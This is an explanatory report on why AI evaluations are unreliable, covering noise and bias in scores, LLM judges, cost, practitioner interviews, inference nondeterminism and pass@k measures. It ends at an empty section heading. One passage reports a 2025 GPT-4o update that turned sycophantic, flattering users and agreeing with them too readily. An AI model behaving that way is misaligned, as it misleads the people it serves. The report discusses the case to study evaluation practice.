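# Reliability problems in evaluating AI systems: consistency, cost and bias

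## What an evaluation consists of and how its result can go wrong

An evaluation gives an AI system tasks, grades what it does and summarises the grades, usually in one number. Companies use evaluations to decide whether a product is ready for customers. Laboratories and government institutes use them to find out what the most capable models can do, including dangerous things. Most of the systems being evaluated run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to a user. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and one grading method that many people share to compare systems.

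People who build evaluations repeatedly complain that results and verdicts change when they should not, that the work is expensive, and that scores are systematically biased in one direction. A small example shows how these problems are connected. A shop has a chatbot that answers questions about orders, deliveries and refunds. Its team has recorded 200 questions from real customers and plans to put them to the chatbot and have a second language model grade the answers.

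### The parts of an evaluation

The team must first decide what it wants to measure, which measurement theory calls the construct. "Helpfulness" is the obvious candidate, but it could mean correct answers, polite answers, or customers who do not have to write again. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level scheme from the social sciences, in which a loose background concept becomes an explicit definition, the definition becomes an instrument (a rubric, a set of instructions for graders, a rule for adding up scores), and the instrument yields measurements. They separate the definition from the instrument so that people who will never read the code, such as the shop's support staff, can still dispute what the instrument ought to measure. Suppose the staff agree that an answer is helpful if it is right under the shop's policies and the customer could act on it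 without asking again.

In this evaluation, each task is one recorded question together with what counts as success. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a good task. The 200 questions also stand in for all the questions customers might send. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring what Matters* that a benchmark's items are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and that how they are chosen affects what the score means. If the team copied its questions from the first week of January, it probably has too many about returned presents.

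An evaluation tests a model together with its scaffold, the software around it. The shop chatbot's scaffold includes a prompt with the shop's rules, a search function over the policy pages and a tool for looking up orders. The chatbot also acts in an environment, in this case an order database. The environment matters once the chatbot can take actions as well as write, because it may tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of one. Each attempt should start from a clean copy of the environment, since leftover files or a shortage of memory can make many tasks fail together for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

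Then something has to grade the result. A program can check the refund table quickly and cheaply, and will give the same verdict every time, but it cannot assess whether an explanation was clear. People can, but they are slow and expensive. An LLM judge is a compromise between the two. It is a language model that receives the question, the answer and a rubric, and returns a pass or a fail. Anthropic describes such graders as flexible and able to handle open-ended answers, but says they cost more than code, vary from one call to the next, and need to be checked against human graders.

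The summary score comes last, and here it is the share of the 200 answers that pass. Other summaries, such as the worst result in any category of question, measure different things. A score also needs a standard to meet, which Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, call the criterion. They treat it as a separate decision from choosing what to measure and how. The shop's criterion is that the chatbot goes live if at least 85% of its answers pass.

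Public benchmarks have the same parts. In GSM8K, an example from Bean and colleagues, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are word problems from school mathematics, and the grader checks whether the final answer matches exactly.

### Noise and bias

Suppose the chatbot's true pass rate, which the team doesn't know, is 80%, meaning that 80% of its answers to all the questions customers might send are helpful. Even a flawless grader would seldom report exactly 80%, because the 200 questions may be slightly easier or harder than usual and the chatbot's wording varies between attempts. This kind of error is called noise, and it varies from one measurement to the next and averages out over many.

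The usual gauge of noise is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and its long-run average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from a large unseen population, which for pass-or-fail grades gives

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the pass rate and n the number of questions. With p at 80% and 200 questions the standard error is 2.8 points. About 95 such tests in 100 would land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. With 2,000 questions the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the range narrows to 78.2–81.8%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the noise takes four times as many questions. They must also be independent of one another: five versions of the same complaint about a late parcel carry less information than five unrelated questions, and the simple formula will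 then understate the noise.

The formula assumes that the team wants to know about questions beyond the 200. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the team cared only about its own 200 questions, there would be no error from the choice of questions, only variation between attempts. A shop needs to know about next month's customers, so it should use generalized accuracy, with its larger error bar.

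Suppose the LLM judge grades the 200 answers, of which 160 are helpful and 40 are not. It wrongly fails two of the good answers and wrongly passes 14 of the bad ones, perhaps because they are fluent and courteous. It therefore passes 172 answers, or 86%, when the correct figure is 80%. On 2,000 questions of the same kind, its pass rate would again be 6 points too high. This is bias, meaning error that consistently goes in one direction and remains however many measurements the team averages.

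Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. It splits exactly:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

The variance is the square of the standard error. At a reported pass rate near 86%, the standard error is a little smaller than before, about 2.5 points with 200 questions and 0.8 with 2,000. The mean squared error is therefore about 6 + 36 = 42 with 200 questions and 0.6 + 36 = 36.6 with 2,000. Its square root is the typical error in points, which falls from 6.5 to 6.05 with ten times as many questions.

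A larger test narrows the 95% interval around the judge's incorrect score of 86%, which makes the interval less likely to contain the true score of 80%. The interval contains the true score about three times in ten with 200 questions and almost never with 2,000. Because 86% meets the 85% criterion, the team releases a chatbot that should have stayed in development.

Bias does less harm to comparisons, but it still affects them. Suppose a new version of the chatbot gives 180 helpful answers out of 200, a true rise from 80% to 90%. If the judge errs at the same rates as before, it will report about 92%, which correctly shows an improvement but puts it at six points instead of ten. If the new version also writes in a style that the judge favours, the comparison may not even show correctly which version is better.

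Whether a given error counts as noise or as bias depends on what changes when somebody repeats the measurement. A team that always uses the same judge has a fixed bias. Across many teams, each picking a judge from the same pool, the same errors look like scatter. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement*, a chapter of the American standards for educational testing, takes the second view: for AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), variation in scores among qualified raters is a source of error like any other. *CyclicJudge* (2026) writes both kinds into one formula for the variance of a benchmark score, with n tasks, m answers to each task, and K judges out of a pool of K_tot:

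σ_α²/n + σ_β²/(nm) + σ_ε²/(nmK) + (σ_γ²/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

The first three terms are noise from the tasks, the answers and the individual verdicts, and all three shrink as the number of tasks grows. The last term comes from differences between judges. It shrinks only as judges are added, and reaches zero when the whole pool grades. However, the formula measures how far each judge leans from the pool's average, so it leaves out any fault that every judge shares. If all the available models grade courteous wrong answers too leniently, using all of them will not remove that error from the shop's results.

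### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory makes a similar distinction between reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and validity is the degree to which the score reflects the property it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientists Adcock and Collier in linking random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

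The match is a good first approximation of validity. A judge that returned the same verdict on the same answer every time would be perfectly reliable and could still be 6 points off. But validity can also fail in a way that no check on the judge will reveal. If the judge agrees with the support staff on all 200 answers, but customers who receive "helpful" answers write back as often as everyone else, then the grading is correct by the shop's definition of "helpful", but that definition doesn't capture what the shop cared about.

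Reliability and validity also require different evidence. A team can study reliability with what it already has, by running the test again, rewording the judge's instructions or swapping the judge. To study validity, it needs evidence from outside. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) says that his method for tracing error through every stage of an evaluation addresses reliability, while checking whether the judge is correct and whether the tasks cover the construct requires external reference data. For the shop, those data might be verdicts from experienced staff or a record of which customers had to ask twice, though staff can misjudge and customers give up for many reasons. Wallach and colleagues hold that evaluators must examine validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context, so evidence that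 a judge works for delivery questions does not show that it works for medical ones.

### Why expense belongs with the other two

Cost belongs in this section because reducing noise and bias takes money, and each requires a different kind of spending. A team can reduce noise by paying for more questions, more attempts at each question, and more calls to the judge. Finding bias requires better measurements, which in practice usually means paying people who know the subject and have time to read carefully.

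If the shop's staff grade all 200 answers correctly, the typical error is 2.8 points, less than half of the 6.05 that remains after the judge has graded 2,000. If the judge were only 1 point too generous, its typical error over 2,000 answers would be about 1.3 points, smaller than the staff's. The sensible way to spend the budget therefore depends on the size of the bias, which the team cannot learn without first paying for some human verdicts.

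If staff regrade a random 50 of the answers, their estimate of the judge's 6-point lean has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so they can hardly distinguish it from no lean. Regrading all 200 reduces the standard error to about 2.0 points.

A tight budget can also affect the choice of construct. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from a group of government bodies, warns that automating favours constructs that a machine can score easily over the ones people want to know about. A shop that can afford only automated scoring, for example, will end up measuring whether the answer contains the correct refund period.

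### Testing a model and testing a product

The shop is testing a product, whereas most public benchmarks test models. Van der Maden and colleagues define model-level evaluation as mainly concerned with an LLM's capabilities, and product-level evaluation as covering the complete system in its context of use, including the user interface and the steps a user goes through. A company choosing between two models for its chatbot can compare their scores on a benchmark of exam questions, but *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) argues that such a ranking is a poor guide to how either model will behave inside an application that has to find the right document before it can answer.

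For some uses, the difference affects safety. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience of checking AI applications in financial institutions to argue that no such system should enter service on benchmark scores alone. They write that fixed benchmarks are poor at capturing problems such as failed searches, misuse of tools and mistakes about when to hand a case to a person. A shop's chatbot can fail in all of these ways even if the model it uses is excellent.

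*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that most public benchmarks test only the model, so each organisation builds its own product tests from scratch. This duplicates work and produces scores that cannot be compared across organisations. Such tests tend to start small. Anthropic advises beginning with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to a system have large effects. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is 8.9 points with 20 tasks and 5.7 with 50. That is precise enough to detect that a change has broken the chatbot, but far too coarse to guide fine adjustments later on.

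The scaffold is part of what the shop is testing, so the team wants the score to reflect its effect. But an evaluator making a claim about a model in general has to pick one scaffold out of many, and another might have given a different score. Messing therefore counts the scaffold, along with the wording of the prompt, as a source of measurement error.

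## What practitioners say goes wrong

Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on LLMs, including engineers, designers, data scientists and two people in marketing. Their employers ranged from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Their products included a tool for writing up clinical conversations, another for analysing legal documents, and two voice systems for cars. Most interviewees used another company's model and built their own software around it.

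The researchers identified ten evaluation activities from the interviews. Four evaluate the product itself: trying it out informally (12 of the 19 described this), collecting feedback from users (17), working with experts (15) and running automated tests (13). Three are design work: deciding what to measure, picking metrics and trying to turn one-off methods into reusable ones. The other three are organizational work: getting colleagues to agree, documenting what the team did, and lobbying for time and money.

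The interviewees also described five challenges. Ten had trouble agreeing with colleagues on what an evaluation was supposed to achieve. Thirteen had trouble defining what to measure and what would count as good, and the same number struggled to choose a method. Ten ran into technical and operational barriers, such as unreliable model services, answers that vary between attempts, and a shortage of people to grade them. The most common challenge, which 17 described, was having evaluation results but being unable to turn them into improvements. The researchers call this the results-actionability gap.

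### The results-actionability gap

Suppose the shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat, when the policy allows 30. The search function may have fetched an outdated page, the prompt may have failed to tell the model to rely on the right page, or the model may have misread that page. The wrong answer alone does not show which part to fix, so the team has to run another test, such as pasting the correct page into the prompt by hand and asking again. If the chatbot now answers correctly, the problem was probably in the search function. One interviewee described faults that came from a combination of six components, which a team could find only by building a separate set of tests.

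Some evaluation results are too vague to show developers what to change. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team accepted her criticism, but it could have responded by changing the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. At another company, nobody could tell an interviewee what the developers would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, which measures how far an answer rests on the documents the system retrieved, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

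The groundedness case seems different from the other two. That company lacked a criterion, which its managers could have set before anyone collected data. Tracing a fault to a component is harder. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, measuring the effect and writing it down. This is sensible, but noise can hide small effects. If the shop tests two prompts on separate sets of 200 questions, with pass rates near 80%, the standard error of the difference is 4 points, so an improvement of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Using the same questions for both prompts helps, but changing one component at a time can still miss a fault that appears only when two components interact.

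The researchers present the gap as new to the literature, although others had heard a related complaint a year earlier. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people between June and August 2024 whose job was to test LLM systems for representational harms, which occur when a system demeans a social group or ignores its existence. Some gave low priority to measuring a harm if they could not already see how to mitigate it, which can leave the harm unmeasured.

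### Complaints about inconsistency

Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied product teams at Microsoft through 26 interviews and a survey with 332 responses. Of those surveyed about LLM features, 65.6% reported that evaluations using LLMs are unreliable and that it often takes several attempts to tell a real fault from a chance failure. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, found similar problems among people who build agents that write and repair software. They interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed another 80. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees had no trustworthy way to tell whether their agent's work was good. One ran an unchanged system twice and got different scores, and could not tell whether a failure came from chance or from the design of the scaffold. "The regression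 test itself is broken," this person said, referring to the test that should reveal when a change has made the system worse.

Results can also change because a supplier has updated the model. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that their systems had improved or worsened even though they had not changed their own code, prompts or tools.

Evaluations written by other people also cause problems. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining inspect_evals, a public collection that the UK AI Security Institute created with two partners. The collection held more than 70 evaluations at the time, and more than 90 by September 2025, according to its maintainer, Arcadia Impact. Volunteers rewrite published evaluations in a common format, run leading models on part of each one, and check that the scores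 are within 5% of the original results. They often have to investigate larger discrepancies because the original authors have not published details such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

*Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (Anthropic, 2023) describes the company's difficulties with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from mathematics to law. Relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change a model's accuracy by about 5%. Laboratories also ran the test in different ways, some of which were known to raise scores, so their published figures were hard to compare.

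Harvey and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. Their interviewees worried about reliability in principle, but none had rejected a public test because its results were unstable. The researchers think this is because people first asked whether a test measured the right thing and suited their product. Many tests failed on those grounds, so nobody went on to check whether they were reliable.

### Complaints about cost

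In the Microsoft survey, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort in testing, 46.5% reported that teams choose their metrics ad hoc, and 36.3% reported that proper evaluation mechanisms were missing or inconsistent. Van der Maden and colleagues misquote two of these figures. They give 76.6% as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, and 36.3% as the share of teams that have proper evaluation mechanisms. The second error makes the lack of such mechanisms look much more common than respondents reported.

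Building a test can be a large project. Anthropic's essay gives the example of BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Eight people developed it over six months, putting in about two person-years of work. One of Anthropic's best engineers then needed a week to get it running on the company's models. Anthropic also tried BIG-bench, a collection of 204 evaluations by more than 450 authors, but gave up because it was too slow and unwieldy. HELM, a suite that Stanford University runs itself, took little engineering effort from Anthropic, but results for a new model could take months.

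To evaluate open-ended conversations, Anthropic mainly relied on crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online. The workers talked to two models at once and picked the more helpful or less harmful reply. Anthropic had to pay them, build an interface, write careful instructions and analyse the data. Workers who probed for harmful replies risked being exposed to them. The workers' verdicts also varied with how creative and motivated they were.

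Product teams often do without a fixed test set. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 case studies of AI agents in real use or in pilots, and 15 of the teams had no benchmark of their own. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling the data could take months. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed charities and other organisations using AI in health, justice and public services. These teams found expert review slow and costly but unavoidable.

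The maintainers of inspect_evals would like contributors to check each new evaluation on all its tasks, but many contributors can afford only a random sample, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that sampling makes the comparison noisier and may miss rare but important cases.

### Complaints about bias

Many interviewees describe problems that would bias results, though few complain of statistical bias itself. Half of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees were uneasy about using any public benchmark, because a model may have seen the questions during training, which would inflate its score. Other faults make a system look worse than it is. Lyu and colleagues heard of software tests that reject valid solutions because the tests are based on outdated requirements. HELM gave every model prompts in the same format, and Anthropic, which had trained Claude on a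 particular dialogue format, thought the results misrepresented its model.

Bias may be underreported because it is hard to notice. If a score is wrong in the same way every time, running the test again won't reveal the error. BBQ produces a score from −1 to 1, where 1 means strong stereotyping and 0 means none. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, and the staff took this as progress. They discovered that the models weren't answering the questions at all only after one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at the company, asked whether they were.

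### Complaints of other kinds

Four of the five challenges that van der Maden and colleagues recorded concern what to measure, why, how, and what to do with the results. Complaints about inconsistency, cost and bias fall mainly under the fifth, technical and operational barriers, which only ten people mentioned.

The most basic of these problems is disagreement about quality. One person Nahar and colleagues interviewed at Microsoft recalled many arguments over what counted as a bug. One of van der Maden's interviewees reported that colleagues had settled on groundedness because they objected to it least. Until a team has defined what counts as a good answer, there is no true pass rate to estimate, so the statistics of noise and bias do not yet apply.

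Public tests seldom meet practitioners' needs. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study based on 19 interviews, found that people were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models, but those working on products and policy often considered them insufficient for real decisions. One of Lyu's interviewees thought developers tuned their systems to public benchmarks so heavily that the scores became worthless within about three months. Harvey and colleagues met people who could not use a public test because of data licences or security rules, and some who built their own because they had no time to look for an existing one.

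In other cases, nobody can check the answer in time. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose mistakes appear only later, as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Fuletra and You point out that when people stop using a product, the cause could be the model, the design, unclear content or the users' expectations.

In 2023 Anthropic was asking specialists to try to get dangerous information out of its models, a practice called red teaming. Its staff described this as "more art than science" because they had no standard procedure for comparing one model with another. Testers needed security clearances for some national-security topics, and those clearances could prevent them from telling the company everything they had found. Testers might also face legal problems if a model revealed controlled information.

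### How much the complaints prove

These studies identify problems more reliably than they measure how common those problems are. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 people and obtained one interview; they found the other participants through contacts, referrals and social media. They decline to estimate how common any difficulty is. Nahar and colleagues emailed 12,878 people at Microsoft and received 332 responses, of which only 182 were to the part of the survey about LLMs. If all 182 answered the question about manual effort, the standard error on the 76.6% is only about 3 percentage points. But people with frustrating experiences may have been more likely to reply, and a larger survey with the same response rate would have the same bias. The low rate is partly due to the mailing list, which included anyone who had contributed to a code repository containing LLM code.

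Pan and colleagues report that 74% of deployed agents depend on human evaluation, but only 31 people answered that question. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 89%.

Nearly all of this evidence also predates the models of 2026. The exception is the interviews by Lyu and colleagues, in which people were still complaining of unstable, expensive and outdated tests in the spring of that year. However, the 20 interviewees all built software agents, and 15 came from large technology companies, so comparing them with the earlier studies cannot show whether matters have improved.

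Complaints also don't show how large an error is. The 65.6% of respondents who found LLM-based evaluations unreliable did not report how often a verdict changes, which could be one time in three or one in fifty. Finding out requires repeating the evaluations and counting the changes.

### Are informal checks good enough?

Twelve of van der Maden's interviewees began with "vibe checks", in which they tried the system by hand and judged whether the output felt right. One called such checks "irreplaceable". Van der Maden and colleagues regard this reliance on manual testing as a necessary adaptation to LLMs, whereas earlier researchers had treated it as a problem to solve. They argue that suppliers build models for general purposes while each product has particular needs; that outputs vary and users legitimately disagree about quality; that familiar metrics don't match users' experience or show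 what to change; and that new evaluation tools take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth. They therefore propose helping teams make their informal checks more systematic rather than replacing them.

In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that its automated evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) concluded that the company's biggest mistake was to trust its metrics over the testers' impressions. The testers' unease was justified, but it gave OpenAI little to act on, because they had mostly worried about tone and style and had not identified sycophancy.

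Informal checks may be less necessary than van der Maden and colleagues suggest. Their interviews show that people rely on these checks, but not whether the checks give correct answers, and nobody compared the checks with how the products later performed. The effort of learning new tools is also an obstacle, but better tools could reduce it. Pan and colleagues found that teams did have fast automated feedback when a program could check the result, as with code that must compile and pass tests. Some teams at Microsoft used LLM judges to check code syntax, which an ordinary program does better.

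Informal checks also tend to use few questions. A chatbot that fails one question in five has about an 11% chance of answering ten in a row correctly, and a ten-question check will miss a fault that affects one answer in a hundred about 90% of the time. The person checking usually also chooses the questions. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes that different users test different tasks and judge the answers by their own standards, which is useful for choosing a personal assistant but less so for a product that must serve everyone. The team with the patronising chatbot noticed nothing wrong with its tone until somebody outside the team tried it.

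Even organised human review can be inaccurate. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), people reviewing one company's agent were right about whether it had completed its task in 67.9% of cases. An LLM judge was right in 75.6%, and people working with the judge were right in 82.1%. Based on these percentages, the sample could be as small as 78 cases. The judge's lead over the people would then be six verdicts, which is weak evidence that the judge was better. The result still suggests that human judgements need checking too.

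Some of van der Maden's interviewees used informal checks in a way that avoids much of this criticism. One tried a few prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generated a larger set of answers under different settings for users to rate. Another wrote criteria based on what he liked and disliked in the output, though he still made the final judgement himself.

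## Different results from repeated runs of the same test

One developer whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed ran an unchanged agent twice and got different scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examines how large such differences usually are by running the same agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. An agent receives a description of an issue and the project's code, edits the code, and passes if automated tests then succeed. The study tested 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ten runs of each produced 60,000 attempts.

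Within each combination, the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the tasks on one scaffold, with nothing changed between runs. The gap between best and worst tends to widen as a team adds runs, but the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a single run from the average, does not. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. Many papers report improvements of this size after running each agent once.

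### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "refund" has a probability of 60% and "exchange" has 30%, a shop's chatbot will sometimes begin an answer about refunds and sometimes one about exchanges. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the most probable token.

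A model run at temperature 0 ought to produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

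The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, adding the first 4 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model performs a very large number of additions to calculate each probability, and a different order can change the last digits of the result.

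The order of the additions changes because a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and its arithmetic routines divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can therefore be repeatable for a given batch and still give a user different answers on different occasions. The changing order is often explained instead by graphics processors (GPUs) doing many additions at once and combining them in whatever order they finish, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this doesn't happen in ordinary use of a language model. When its staff repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result each time.

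These rounding differences are tiny, and they change the output only when the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains. But a long answer can contain many such near ties, and once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy at temperature 0 varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 reduced the variation considerably.

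Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the best version of this fix. Teams that run their own model can accept slower runs in exchange for consistent answers, but this usually isn't an option for those that rent a model from a supplier.

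Even where it works, removing the randomness does not necessarily make the score more accurate. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if it would get it right 60% of the time at normal temperature, and always gets it wrong if it would get it right 40% of the time. The variance of a single run's score is the same at both settings. At normal temperature, two-thirds of that variance comes from randomness in the model's answers, which the team can average away by asking each question several times. At temperature 0, all of it comes from the choice of questions, so repeating them does not reduce it.

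A lower temperature can also change the ability that the team is trying to measure. On one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. When Bjarnason and colleagues compared the two settings for six pairings of model and scaffold, the standard deviation of the scores was higher at temperature 0 in four pairings and the same in two. Each standard deviation comes from only ten runs and is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, so the results are better evidence that temperature 0 failed to make the scores steadier than that it made them less steady.

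### How small differences grow in an agent's work

An agent works through many steps that each depend on earlier ones, such as reading a file, running a command and deciding what to do next based on the result. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same task and found that DeepSWE-preview's attempts typically first differed at the fifth token at its recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Both points are very early in the attempt.

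In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. Two attempts at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. The model then planned to search for a particular piece of code in the first attempt, and to check Django's source code in the second. In the first, it searched a single file and eventually put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task. The researchers attribute the different outcomes to the early difference in wording. This is plausible, but the attempts could also have diverged at many later points, and one example can't show which of them mattered.

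Long tasks are also fragile for a simpler reason, which is that the agent has to meet many requirements in the same attempt. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in business software, most of which took more than 100 steps. If a task has 12 requirements and the agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it will meet all 12 only 54% of the time. In practice, a single mistake can cause several failures. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 created a customer record under the name of a contact person instead of the company. The check on the customer's name was worth only one of the 33 points, but the agent lost ten because it had attached the invoices and the payment to the wrong record. Because failures like these are not independent, the chance of a perfect attempt is higher than multiplication suggests.

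Some of these failures happen by chance on a particular attempt. Shi and colleagues gave four models three attempts at each task and kept the best result, which raised the average score by about 8 points. This score gives partial credit, and even the strongest models completed fewer than 4% of the tasks in full.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators use three measures to describe how success varies between attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are

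pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task in six of ten attempts. Any five of those attempts must include a success, because only four failed, so pass@5 is 100%. Only six of the 252 possible sets of five consist entirely of successes, so pass^5 is 2.4%.

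On the scaffold it was trained with, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In five attempts, it would solve about 16% of the tasks every time, fail 47% every time, and get mixed results on the remaining 37%. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent almost always fails many of the tasks and almost always solves others. Bjarnason and colleagues give 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but that is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 for DeepSWE-preview is 37.4 points.

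Which measure a team should use depends on what happens to the failures. A programmer who can run tests on five proposed repairs and keep the one that works should use pass@5. The shop's customers see only one answer and can't tell whether another attempt would have been better, so pass@1 gives the proportion who get good service. Pass^k matters when the same request will come up repeatedly and each failure is serious.

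An overall score can be fairly steady while individual results change a great deal. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 scenarios. Its overall quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. But on the automated checks, it passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and got mixed results on the other 16. Differences in the agent's work between runs caused most of the variation in the overall score, although the LLM judges that produced part of the score also varied. A developer who changed the agent and then looked at one failed scenario could easily blame the change for a failure that would have happened anyway.

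These studies used models that were well behind the best of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models, including several of the strongest, on questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

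The top five models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

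Much of the drop is arithmetic, since one wrong answer in 16 fails a family. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of single tries correctly. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 tries right only 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. The other half came from questions that it sometimes got right, and only this half is inconsistency between runs.

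In the first half, models may appear inconsistent between versions of a question because some versions are harder. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors. Kelly and colleagues checked the variants for ambiguity, but the people who supplied the human baseline answered only the original questions, getting 90.8% right. Nobody tested whether they would find the variants equally easy or answer 16 in a row correctly. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the error rates do not apply to everyday requests.

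### Differences in the set-up

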